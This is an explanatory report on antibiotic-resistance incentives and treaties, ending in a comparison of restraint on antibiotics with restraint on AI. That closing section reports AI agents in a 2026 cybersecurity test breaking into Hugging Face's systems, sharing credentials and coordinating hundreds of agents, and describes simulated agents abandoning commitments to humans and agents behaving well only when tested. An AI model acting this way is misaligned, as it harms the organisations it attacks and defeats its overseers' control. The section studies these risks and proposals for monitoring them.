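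The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit organisation that WHO helped to set up in 2016, works on drugs that are closer to reaching patients. It sponsored the main trial of zoliflodacin, a drug that had passed between companies and had little prospect of large sales. GARDP holds the rights in most low- and middle-income countries, while a commercial partner sells the drug in richer markets. This is probably the clearest success for non-profit development, but GARDP had aimed to deliver five new treatments by 2025. When GARDP published *Strengthening WHO's role in public health innovation* (2026), its portfolio also included two earlier-stage drugs and trials of antibiotic combinations for newborns with sepsis.

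More than 20 drug companies set up the AMR Action Fund in 2020 with nearly $1 billion. It invests in small companies during the later, more expensive trials, and aims to bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030. One of its first investments was in Venatorx, whose combination of cefepime and taniborbactam was still in development when WHO made its 2025 count. The fund expects governments to provide pull incentives. Without them, the companies it invests in could reach the market and still go bankrupt, as Achaogen did.

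### Paying for availability

Delinkage means paying a drug's maker an amount that doesn't depend on how much it sells. If a health service pays £10 million a year for an antibiotic, the company receives the same amount whether doctors treat 50 patients or 5,000. The company no longer gains by promoting the drug, and doctors can hold it back without bankrupting the company. The health service takes on the risk of paying for a drug it hardly uses, much as a household pays for fire insurance.

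Britain was the first country to test full delinkage based on a drug's value to its health service. In July 2022, NHS England began paying fixed annual fees of up to £10 million each for Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. Shionogi's first contract ran until June 2025 (NHS England, *Provision of a New Antimicrobial to the NHS in England*, 2022). Both drugs were already on sale elsewhere, so the pilot could show that such contracts work in practice, but not that they lead companies to develop new antibiotics.

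The expanded scheme has a budget of £100 million a year and pays between £5 million and £20 million for each drug, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024). That is enough for five to 20 drugs. Part of the fee depends on the company's performance, but not on how much of the drug is used. The scheme covers the whole United Kingdom, and NHS England planned to start the contracts on 1 April 2026. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost, has since been given the job of helping to design the next tender, according to the procurement website Stotles.

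Sweden tried a cheaper form of delinkage from 2020 to 2022. The government guaranteed the makers of five antibiotics a minimum annual income of about 4 million kronor (roughly $400,000) per drug if they kept stocks ready for Swedish hospitals. If hospitals bought 3 million kronor worth of a drug in a year, the state paid the remaining million. The scheme improved supply, but its designers didn't expect such small payments to fund research. Japan began a similar guarantee for cefiderocol in 2023, with a first-year budget of 1.1 billion yen (about $8 million), and Canada has worked on a pilot.

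### America's unfinished bill

The PASTEUR Act would do much more. It would pay the maker of an important new antibiotic or antifungal between $75 million and $300 million a year, depending on the drug's novelty and its benefit to patients and public health, according to the AMR Action Fund's *CIDRAP* summary. The current version would cost $6 billion. If each contract lasted ten years, that would pay for two drugs at the top rate or eight at the bottom. Payments would end once a generic competitor entered the market, but would continue if the CDC later dropped the bacterium the drug targets from its list of threats, according to AMR.Solutions' *House PASTEUR Act of 2026 Section by Section* (2026). That protection matters to investors because a drug might remove the threat it was developed to treat.

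The PASTEUR Act has support from members of both parties but has never reached a floor vote since its introduction in 2020, as CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports. Five House members reintroduced it in February 2026, and the House sent it to committees. A Senate version followed in June. Congress would have to commit money now for drugs that voters may not need for years, which may explain why broad support has not brought the bill to a vote.

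Senator Bennet's office cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, that spending $63 billion a year on antibiotic research and access worldwide would produce $1.7 trillion a year in health and economic benefits. The estimate doesn't show what the bill is worth, because it includes access to treatment as well as new drugs and is based on annual spending of more than ten times the bill's entire budget.

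### Europe's vouchers

The EU has chosen a reward that requires no payment from its budget. A company that develops a "priority antimicrobial" can get a transferable exclusivity voucher, which gives one medicine an extra year of data protection. During that year, generic manufacturers can't rely on the original medicine's trial data to get their versions approved. The company can use the voucher on another of its medicines or sell it once to another company.

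The price of a voucher depends on how buyers compete for it. Suppose an extra year of protection is worth €200 million to one company, €150 million to a second and €80 million to a third. If one voucher is for sale, the first company can win it with a bid just over €150 million. Health systems pay about €200 million more for that company's medicine, of which the antibiotic developer receives about €150 million and the company keeps about €50 million. If two vouchers are for sale at once, the first two companies need only outbid the third. Health systems then pay about €350 million more, but the two developers receive only about €160 million between them.

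This is one reason lawmakers limited the scheme to five vouchers or 15 years, whichever comes first. Hogan Lovells' *Transferable Exclusivity Voucher for priority antimicrobials under the EU Pharma Law Package* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted the money to reach antibiotic developers rather than the companies that buy the vouchers. Even with €150 million, the antibiotic in the earlier example would be worth only about a third of the $1 billion it might have cost.

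To limit the cost to health systems, the EU also excludes from the voucher scheme any other medicine with annual EU sales above €490 million in any of its first four years. Sales could be much higher by the time the extra year begins, so this doesn't firmly cap the cost. Companies must use the voucher in the fifth or sixth year of the medicine's data protection, which gives generic manufacturers some warning of the delay. Crowell & Moring's *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2026) notes that vouchers can still delay patients' access to affordable medicines.

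A voucher also gives a company little reason to keep supplying the antibiotic once it has sold the voucher. Before granting one, the EU requires proof that the company can supply enough of the drug. The European Commission can revoke the voucher if the company fails to meet a request for supply, but only if the voucher has not yet been sold. The European Parliament wanted stronger guarantees, but the final compromise left them out.

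The same reform lets EU countries buy antibiotics jointly through subscriptions whose payments depend only partly, or not at all, on sales. This would do more to keep a drug available, but countries don't have to take part or provide any money. After the Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026, a German network of AMR specialists urged its government to fund the subscriptions, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026). CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma* explains that the law still had to be signed and published, and would take effect 20 days after publication. The voucher rules apply from that date, so no company could have received a voucher by early December.

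### Why each country waits for another

Each government gains if another pays for a new antibiotic, and the bill is large. The economist Kevin Outterson, who directs CARB-X, estimated in 2021 that a fully delinked reward, which replaces all of a company's income from sales, would need to total about $3.1 billion per drug worldwide, or $310 million a year for ten years. That is well above the $163 million calculated earlier, partly because the reward must also cover the cost of supplying the drug.

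The table shows what the national payments would be worth to a developer at launch if each lasted ten years, again discounted at 10%.

| Payment for one drug | Per year | Value at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's guarantee, at most | $0.4 million | $2.5 million |
| Britain, top rate | about $26 million | $160 million |
| United States, proposed lowest rate | $75 million | $461 million |
| United States, proposed highest rate | $300 million | $1.84 billion |

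Britain's top rate is close to a fair share. The country has about 7% of the combined GDP of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, and 7% of $310 million is about $22 million. The American share would be nearly 60%, or about $180 million, which is within the PASTEUR Act's range. Britain's payments can't support a new antibiotic alone, but the highest American payment almost could. Other governments therefore have a reason to wait for Congress, and members of Congress have a reason to ask why Americans should pay for everyone.

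A country that doesn't pay may not get the drug, however, because companies can choose where to sell. Outterson and colleagues found in 2021 that only two of 18 new antibacterials had reached the market in Canada. This makes free riding riskier than with restraint, where a farmer who keeps using antibiotics still benefits when others cut back. Subscriptions take advantage of this by making supply part of the contract. Even so, a government may prefer to buy a few packs in an emergency and let others pay to keep the factory open.

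### Windfalls, access and prevention

Pull incentives may pay companies for drugs they would have sold anyway, or for small improvements on old ones. The public may also pay twice, first through research grants and then through the reward. The EU makes companies disclose the direct financial support they received, but disclosure alone doesn't reduce the voucher's value. Britain and the PASTEUR Act partly address this problem by paying more for more valuable drugs. A government could also deduct earlier grants from the reward, although deducting them in full would weaken the incentive to accept them. Overpayment is a real risk with vouchers, whose value depends on the medicine they protect and not on how useful the antibiotic is. The risk seems smaller for subscriptions, at least while payments in most countries are far below the cost of development.

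The more serious objection is that the drugs may not reach the people who need them most. Researchers at GARDP estimated in 2025 that only about 7% of people with carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative infections in eight low- and middle-income countries received a suitable antibiotic in 2019. Yukiko Nakatani, then WHO's head of AMR, said that new antibacterials were failing to reach patients "in countries of all income levels" (ContagionLive, *WHO analysis highlights antibacterial pipeline challenges and progress*). According to Crowell & Moring, EU lawmakers considered requiring companies in the subscription scheme to submit a plan for supplying other countries in critical need, but dropped the idea to make the scheme more attractive.

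Supporters can reply that no country gets a drug that nobody develops, and that access can be arranged separately, as with GARDP's rights to zoliflodacin. In 2022 Shionogi licensed cefiderocol to GARDP for 135 countries, but in 2026 GARDP still listed expanding access to it as a project. A licence doesn't pay for the tests, hospital beds or doses that patients need. Making access a condition of the reward would give governments more influence than asking for it afterwards, because the company would still want their money.

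Prevention might also save more lives for the same money. The 2024 UN declaration suggests that it could avert 750,000 deaths a year in poorer countries, while Naghavi and colleagues forecast that new Gram-negative drugs could avert about 430,000 a year worldwide. The estimates use different methods and neither includes costs, so they can't settle which is the better investment. But they make it hard to justify paying for new drugs at the expense of sanitation or vaccines.

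New drugs can still treat people who are already infected, which prevention can't do. Even an excellent hospital can't prevent every infection in patients whose immune systems have been weakened by chemotherapy. Antibiotics also take so long to develop that governments can't wait until the existing ones have failed. And spending on new drugs doesn't have to compete directly with spending on sanitation. The PASTEUR Act would spend $6 billion over several years in the United States, which already has clean water, while the largest gains from sanitation are in countries the bill would not fund.

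## Would a binding treaty work better than voluntary commitments?

Governments can break their promises on AMR without penalty because none is binding. Some lawyers and health researchers want a treaty instead. Whether it would work better depends on what it contains. A treaty that cut off trade in meat from animals raised with antibiotic growth promoters would give farmers and governments a reason to change. One that required only pledges and reports would add little to what already exists, and similar treaties have a poor record.

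### One bargain over access, restraint and new drugs

Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto, the researcher Isaac Weldon and many co-authors have argued for a treaty. *Governing Global Antimicrobial Resistance* (Weldon, Rogers Van Katwyk et al., 2022) starts from the claim that every antimicrobial anyone takes has global implications. Hoffman, Weldon and their allies want governments to negotiate access to antibiotics, restraint in using them and money for new ones together, because different countries care about different issues.

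Suppose that limiting antimicrobial use on farms costs a poorer country 3 and is worth 5 to a richer one. Supplying drugs to the poorer country's clinics costs the richer one 2 and is worth 4 to the poorer. Neither country gains by acting alone. If they agree to do both, the poorer country gains 1 and the richer one gains 3. But once the clinics have their drugs, the poorer country can save 3 by lifting the limits on its farms, so the agreement still needs a way to keep those limits in place.

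In their 2022 paper on a pandemic treaty, Weldon and colleagues added a fourth part, shared funding for preventing infections. Such funding could make the bargain easier to reach, since clean water and vaccines help a country whether or not others keep their word.

### Pledges on the Paris model

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own climate target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Each target should be more ambitious than the last. Countries are legally required to submit targets but not to meet them. *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* recommends a similar cycle for AMR, with a concrete global goal and a regular scientific stocktake. Some duties would apply to every country and others would vary. For example, every government might have to report antibiotic use, while only rich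 ones had to pay into a fund.

Countries already have much of this in voluntary form: national action plans, a yearly self-assessment, a global target for deaths and a UN review due in 2029. A treaty modelled on the Paris Agreement would add a duty to set numerical targets and keep raising them. That would change things for farms, since few governments have reported any target for them to WOAH. But a government could still choose an easy target, miss a hard one without penalty, or leave the treaty. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026.

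National targets suit AMR because the problem differs so much between countries. Pitchforth, Smith and colleagues, in *Global action on antimicrobial resistance*, compared AMR with climate change and tobacco, and concluded that countries may do best with shared goals and their own targets. They note that WHO's tobacco treaty drew largely on measures that several rich countries already had. Copying rich countries' prescription laws for antibiotics would be a worse mistake in places without doctors to prescribe them. Rubin (2019), in *The glocalization of antimicrobial stewardship*, also warns against focusing too much on binding global rules. These are good arguments for flexibility, but a government can set its own targets without a treaty.

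### Why the ozone treaty is hard to copy

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is treaty supporters' favorite example. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed it within two years of the discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica, even though American industries worth over $350 billion in today's money depended on the chemicals. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, including Hoffman, 2024) reports that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

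The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but later amendments required an almost complete phase-out by 1996. More than 140 developing countries that used no more than 0.3 kg per person got an extra ten years. A fund paid for their factories to switch to other chemicals and has supported over 8,600 projects.

Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer countries to trade with, so staying out became more expensive. A treaty can overcome free riding this way. In the example of the 100 farms, a trading loss of more than $9,800 would wipe out what a farm gains by using antibiotics while others abstain.

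| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | A few chemical makers and the industries they supplied | Vast numbers of doctors, patients, farmers and shopkeepers |
| Aim | End nearly all use | Cut waste while more of the people who need the drugs get them |
| Substitutes | Available, or close to it | None for many infections |
| Main cost | Converting factories, mostly once | Laboratories, clinics and staff, every year |

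*A framework for improved one health governance and policy making* likens resistance to diffuse pollution, which comes from too many small sources for inspectors to visit them all. Funding is also a difficulty. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues cite estimates that containing AMR would cost $4 billion to $9 billion a year worldwide. By the end of 2022, donors had committed about $26.6 million to the AMR trust fund, less than 1% of the low estimate for one year.

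Trade limits can't apply to medicines either. Refusing to sell antibiotics to a country outside the treaty would punish its patients for its government's choice. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues call this unethical and suggest using trade limits against unsustainable use on farms instead. They propose phasing out antimicrobials in food-producing animals at a pace that depends on each country's wealth and nutrition. This goes too far if it includes treating sick animals. A phase-out makes more sense for growth promoters, the use of antibiotics that most resembles CFCs. Denmark's pig industry gave them up at little cost.

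The EU already refuses meat from animals that were given antimicrobials to promote growth, but exporters can sell that meat elsewhere. If several large importers joined a treaty with the same rule, exporters would have fewer other buyers. The treaty would have much less effect in countries that raise meat mainly for their own people, including some where antimicrobial use is growing fastest.

The ozone treaty may also get too much credit. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFCs were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily. One group of CFC substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to warm the climate, so members amended the treaty in 2016 to limit those too. Farmers who lose one antibiotic can likewise switch to another that does similar damage, as Danish farmers did when they switched to tylosin.

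### What happened after other treaties

The broadest evidence on treaties is discouraging. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked for every study that had quantified a treaty's effects. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They could pool results from 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties.

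The pooled studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, so the researchers combined them by converting each result to a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A 10% cut in pollution with a standard error of 5 percentage points has a Z-statistic of 2, and so does a 1% cut with a standard error of half a point. The method is therefore better at detecting whether treaties had an effect than at measuring how large it was.

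Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, though those with enforcement did better. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

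That result counts against a Paris-style AMR treaty, which would depend on oversight and transparency, but is more favourable to a treaty with trade limits. Expulsion would matter only if members got something valuable, such as laboratory funding or a market for their meat, which is another reason to cover everything in one agreement.

The review is weaker evidence than its title suggests. "No measurable effect" can mean that a treaty failed or that nobody studied it well enough, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. Better studies can change the answer, as they did for three air-pollution protocols agreed in 1985, 1988 and 1991, none of which used trade sanctions. Earlier work had found no effect from the first and a small one from the second, but newer research published by the London School of Economics found that the protocols directly caused sizeable cuts in emissions.

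Countries also choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members differ in other ways, which can badly mislead researchers. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) reran 94 statistical models from 16 studies to test whether membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor appeared to affect outcomes it had little or no reason to affect. It appeared to affect 34% of them, when chance alone should produce about 5%. The article predates the review, but the problem applies to the kind of study the review pooled, and pooling doesn't remove a bias that many studies share.

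This makes the success of trade treaties less certain, along with some of the apparent harm from other treaties. For instance, the review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman think this could be because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards. But if those governments were already getting worse, the convention may have done no harm.

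The enforcement finding has a similar weakness, because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. But the researchers had planned the comparison in advance, stating in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* that they would compare treaties by policy area and by enforcement.

Studies found the largest effects when countries signed a treaty, much smaller ones when they ratified it and none when it came into force. Hoffman thinks treaties work by changing what governments regard as normal behaviour. If he is right, a voluntary declaration on AMR might achieve some of the same effect. But governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change, in which case neither the signature nor the law caused the change.

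The review compared treaties with having no treaty, not with voluntary commitments, which may do even worse than treaties. In 2010 the World Health Assembly adopted a voluntary code to limit the recruitment of health workers from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that four years later, most people interviewed in four high-income countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Interviews in four countries can't settle the question, but the code resembles the Global Action Plan, which the Assembly also adopted without penalties.

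A binding treaty can also be useful in court. Uruguay relied on the tobacco treaty when it defended its cigarette rules against a legal challenge, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. An AMR treaty could similarly help a country in a trade dispute defend a ban on meat raised with growth promoters, even though international food standards still allow some of those drugs.

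### Taxes, permits and shared benefits

Other tools from environmental policy could work with or without a treaty. In *How Can Environmental Governance Help Us Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance?*, Weldon, Liddell and Outterson suggest combining laws and public spending with market tools and local control. They recommend adapting the mix to each place, and warn that a tax on antibiotics may work in one setting and fail in another.

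Taxing each of the 100 farms $19,800, the harm it did to the others, would lead all of them to stop. Taxing farms also mostly avoids the main problem with taxing human medicine, that poor patients may be unable to pay. Denmark has taxed veterinary antibiotics for about a decade, at rates from under 1% of the price for narrow-spectrum penicillins to about 11% for drugs that are critical in human medicine. The tax's effect is hard to separate from that of Denmark's limits on antibiotic use in each herd, and 11% of a cheap drug's price is probably far less than the harm its use does to others.

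With tradable permits, a government fixes total use and lets users buy and sell shares of it. Suppose two farms each use 100 kg of antibiotics and the government issues each a permit for 60 kg. The first farm can cut its use for $10 a kilogram and the second for $60. If each cuts 40 kg, they spend $2,800 between them. If the first instead cuts 80 kg and sells its spare 40 kg allowance to the second, the same total reduction costs $800.

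This works well for carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it comes from, but resistance is more local. The second farm still uses 100 kg, so its workers and neighbours miss the benefit of a cut nearby. Permits measured in kilograms would also encourage farms to switch to stronger drugs. No country appears to have created a market in antibiotic permits. Denmark's herd limits come closest, but farmers can't trade them.

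Benefit sharing comes from agreements on biodiversity, under which a company that profits from a plant or microbe owes something to the country that supplied it. For example, a company that developed an antibiotic from Nigerian soil bacteria might have to supply it to Nigeria cheaply. This could give poorer countries a stake in new drugs and a reason to use them carefully. The closest working arrangements for antibiotics are probably licences such as GARDP's for zoliflodacin, but those depend on a contract with one company rather than a general duty.

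### The pandemic agreement and what could follow it

Treaty supporters had hoped to use the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025. The agreement includes general duties on prevention and surveillance that may help against resistant bacteria, but it sets no limits on antibiotic use and doesn't include the bargain that Weldon and colleagues proposed. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues write that the July 2024 draft already lacked provisions focused on AMR, and they mention a separate protocol as one way to add them later.

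The tobacco treaty offers a precedent for an AMR protocol, since its members adopted one on illicit trade in 2012, though it took six years to come into force. An AMR protocol would bind only the countries that joined it, and negotiations could easily fail or produce something too weak to matter. Governments that wouldn't accept a voluntary 30% cut in farm use of antimicrobials in 2024 are unlikely to accept a binding one. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, which discusses rules for companies that sell made-to-order DNA, calls treaties the strongest tool available but predicts that governments will have trouble agreeing on new duties in the present political climate.

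A treaty among a smaller group of countries might work better. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because countries in large meetings weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Another possible reason is that small groups consist of countries that already agree. The 47 countries that endorsed numerical farm targets in Muscat had that advantage, but their manifesto gave other countries no reason to join. A group of large meat importers could give them one by refusing meat raised with growth promoters. It could also offer poorer exporters more time and money to comply, as the ozone treaty did.

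## How closely does restraint on AI resemble restraint on antibiotics?

A treaty on antibiotics would have to change what vast numbers of doctors, farmers and shopkeepers do, whereas restraint on AI could begin with a handful of companies. Restraint on AI means slowing, limiting or attaching conditions to the training and release of the most capable general-purpose models. Training is the expensive process in which a model learns from data, and release is when a developer lets other people use it. A government might require safety tests before release, for example, or companies might agree to delay a larger model. Free riding threatens both kinds of restraint, but the problems differ in what adapts, who controls it and what people give up by holding back.

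### Feature by feature

| Feature | Antibiotics | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Billions of patients, plus doctors, farmers and sellers | A few companies and states in the lead, with others behind them |
| Who gains | The patient or farmer, and the drug's maker | Developers, their customers and their home countries |
| Who is harmed | Mostly other people, now and later | Potentially anyone, including the developer |
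| Measuring use | Many countries count sales, but few record why a drug was used | Training needs large computing clusters, while everyday use is spread widely |
| Cost of holding back | About 1% of production costs for Danish pig farmers, but possibly death for a patient | Lost sales, and perhaps a lost lead over rivals |
| Speed of change | Resistance can appear within a year, but the harm builds up over decades | Agents can pass on new methods within hours |
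| Reversibility | Resistance sometimes recedes, often slowly | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall published copies |
| Rivalry between states | Trade in meat, and who pays for new drugs | Economic and military advantage |

Estimates of the number of actors depend on what one counts. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that only a handful of firms and states have the clusters of specialised chips needed for frontier models. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) describes the barriers to entry as low and falling, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reached similar performance in early 2025 with far more efficient training. These accounts can both be right, because few companies can build the most capable model at any given time, but more of them can match it later. An agreement among the leaders would therefore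 gain time, but it would have to include more companies to keep working.

Measurement also differs between training a model and running it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that arms control is a poor guide to monitoring models in use, because that involves many small transactions across many providers and users. Its preferred models are monitoring for side effects once a drug is on sale, aviation safety reports and money-laundering checks, which it considers the closest match. Training is more concentrated, but Dasdan thinks outsiders can't verify it because developers can train models covertly and copy them instantly. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), however, describes a 2023 analysis in which Baker argued that verification might be manageable if inspectors tracked chips instead of software. Counting chips, like counting kilograms of antibiotics, would show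 how much someone is using but not what for.

Rivalry between states is probably the largest difference in the table. Foster and Grundmann think a country that uses fewer antibiotics can reduce resistance at home even if its neighbours do less. Such a country also gives up no military advantage by feeding fewer antibiotics to its livestock. A country that holds back on AI would still be exposed to dangerous models built elsewhere, and it might fall behind militarily because, as Dasdan notes, the same research serves civilian and military purposes.

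### A comparison with the 1940s

In a report for the research group AI Impacts, Stewart compared AI in 2023 with antibiotics in the 1940s on five criteria: how early the warning came, how new the problem was, how much scientists agreed, how complicated the prediction was, and how much feedback people got on their attempts to deal with the problem.

The timing of the two problems looked similar. Stewart suggests that antibiotic resistance became urgent in the late 1960s, at least 20 years after Fleming's warning, and that people had been discussing the dangers of advanced AI for about 16 years. Both problems were new, but AI was newer because nobody could experiment on a superhuman intelligence, whereas researchers had made staphylococci resistant to penicillin in the laboratory by 1942.

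Fleming's prediction combined several smaller ones. For it to come true, penicillin had to become plentiful, someone had to develop a form patients could swallow, and patients had to misuse it. A doctor writing in 1944 thought penicillin posed less danger of resistance than the sulphonamides, because it was too hard to administer for people to treat themselves. Stewart considers predictions about AI even more complex, because they rest on theory less established than natural selection.

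Scientists also seemed to agree more about antibiotics than they do about AI. In 1947 the British health minister told Parliament that the experts he had consulted, including Fleming, were unanimous about the danger of unrestricted penicillin sales. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, 18% of machine-learning experts said that the problem of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was not real or not important. A few experts chosen by a government are not comparable to a survey, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Agreement also had less effect than one might expect. Research interest fell in the 1950s as new antibiotics kept arriving, and both Britain and the United States soon allowed the drugs in animal feed.

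Laboratory evidence about antibiotics came quickly, but policy was slow to respond. Sixteen years passed between Parliament's decision to allow penicillin in animal feed and the Swann report's call for limits. Stewart thinks this was fast enough to avoid the worst outcome, because resistance spread slowly. The same delay could be far too long for AI.

AI researchers have more evidence than they did in 2023. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) draws on the investigators' reports to describe how the agents had been sharing discoveries and login credentials on a message board they had set up. About ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent found it, adopted an earlier agent's mistaken idea of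 how their task would be scored, and began to organise hundreds of others. At least one agent called the attack unethical and declined to join.

Investigators could read the agents' messages and written reasoning, a kind of feedback that Stewart's comparison lacked, but policymakers can learn much less from one incident reconstructed afterwards than from years of hospital records. It is harder to say whether scientific agreement has grown. In 2025, Hatz still listed the lack of global consensus on AI's risks among the differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

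### Selection among AI agents

Chassang, of Princeton University, compares the spread of methods between AI agents to the spread of plasmids between bacteria. A plasmid can carry resistance into an unrelated species, and a file or message can carry a way around a safeguard to an agent with a different origin.

Chassang also tested how good behaviour might disappear from a population of agents. AI agents ran 100 simulated farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and had to trade with each other to make beer. Each agent followed a short list of written principles and decided how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms changed hands, and the agents that had invested most were most likely to win them and pass on their principles. The agents also revised their principles after each round. All four groups below started with an instruction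 to send humans at least half their beer, though the last group could send less when a trading partner wouldn't share.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Share with humans | 14% |
| Share, and refuse to trade with agents that don't | 22% |
| Also refuse agents that aren't selective about their own partners | 27% |
| Apply these rules strictly only while most agents are sharing | 33% |

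Sharing declined in every group, and in the first three it averaged only about 6% over the last 20 rounds. It declined because good behaviour slows growth in Chassang's game. An agent that gives away half its beer is half as likely to win a new farm as one that makes the same amount and keeps it all. This is close to the opposite of what happens with bacteria, where resistance usually slows growth.

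This shows a way alignment could fail, but it can't show how likely that is. Chassang set high rates of turnover and rewriting to speed up the process, and let the agents read one another's principles, which real agents might hide. Also, information and goals spread in the Hugging Face attack, but there is no indication in the reports that the agents made full copies of themselves.

### Three lessons, and where they stop

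Antibiotic doses too low to stop ordinary bacteria can still favour resistant ones. Chassang's first lesson from this is that an AI agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards without being contained may learn to evade them and pass on what it learned. An AI laboratory with poor security therefore puts everyone else at risk. Chassang recommends detecting misbehaviour early, containing the agent and keeping other agents away from whatever it produced. Strong safeguards would need these measures too, because they could stop most agents and still leave the ones that can evade them, as a proper dose of penicillin on a hospital ward can leave resistant bacteria.

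Stress tests also need oversight. Microbiologists follow biosafety rules when they deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics to learn how resistance evolves. Chassang wants similar rules for experiments that extend an AI system's capabilities or test ways around its safeguards, with stricter requirements as the possible capabilities become more dangerous. An American policy of July 2026 bars federal support for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more harmful. This precedent would transfer badly to AI, because a condition on federal money would not bind a company that pays for its own experiments.

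The remaining lesson is to keep some models in reserve, as doctors do with WHO's Reserve antibiotics. If developers release their most capable models widely and at once, other agents can adapt to them. Chassang suggests keeping the models used for monitoring ahead of those in general use. The maker of a reserve antibiotic earns little from it, and an AI developer would likewise lose sales by holding back its best model.

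Chassang also explains that the comparison is limited because AI agents, unlike bacteria, can plan ahead. An agent might anticipate a safeguard before meeting it, or behave well only during a test. Chassang therefore turns to research on insurgencies, where governments depend on local people to report fighters hiding among them. Developers could train agents to recognise misbehaviour in other agents and report it to humans. Antibiotic policy has no equivalent, since harmless bacteria can't report resistant ones to doctors.

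### The drug and the microbe

A more basic difference is that the two kinds of restraint limit different things. Doctors use antibiotics sparingly so that the drugs will keep working against microbes, which adapt to them. Restraint on AI limits how developers build and sell the thing that may adapt. The closest AI equivalent to an antibiotic is a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and restraint on AI does not mean using fewer safeguards.

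Restraint on AI is more powerful than restraint on antibiotics in one respect, because developers can prevent a danger at its source and doctors can't. Harmful bacteria would exist even if every drug company closed, and people would die of infections that antibiotics could have cured. A more capable AI model exists only if someone trains it. If developers hold back, though, people also lose whatever good the model would have done.

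Antibiotic makers have a weak commercial reason to limit sales, because overselling an antibiotic eventually damages the product. An AI model doesn't stop working when a million more people use it, so its developer lacks even that reason, though a serious accident could still ruin the company.

### Is AI a commons problem at all?

Dasdan argues that AI and antibiotics are the same kind of tragedy and that AI is an extreme case. Such a tragedy requires five conditions: several parties decide independently; each one's choice can harm the others; each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do; all would be better off if all held back; and enforcement is difficult. Dasdan rates the severity of each condition as 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, then multiplies the five ratings and takes the fifth root to get a "Tragedy Index".

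| Condition | Antibiotics | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of actors | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm to others | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of holding back alone | 100 | 10,000 |
| Loss if nobody holds back | 100 | 10,000 |
| Difficulty of enforcement | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Tragedy Index** | **398** | **3,981** |

"Transformative AI" here means systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence. Dasdan scores today's competition between AI companies at about 1,000, the same as climate change, but the ratings given for it (four of 1,000 and one of 10,000) work out to about 1,585.

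The tenfold gap between AI and antibiotics depends on the scale. If each step up doubled the rating instead of multiplying it by ten, AI would score only twice as high. Dasdan acknowledges that ten is a somewhat arbitrary choice, and presents the index as a rough heuristic in a preliminary working paper. AI would still score higher with a different multiplier, but that result depends on one person's ratings. The top rating for enforcement, for instance, assumes that verification is practically impossible, which Baker disputes.

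Critics question whether developers are in a trap. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argued against treating artificial general intelligence as inevitable. One critic replied that developers would suffer in a catastrophe as well as share in the profits, so they already have strong reasons to avoid recklessness. On this view, developers continue because they think the danger is smaller or the benefits larger than their opponents do. An agreement between companies could not resolve this, because it would be an ordinary disagreement about facts and values.

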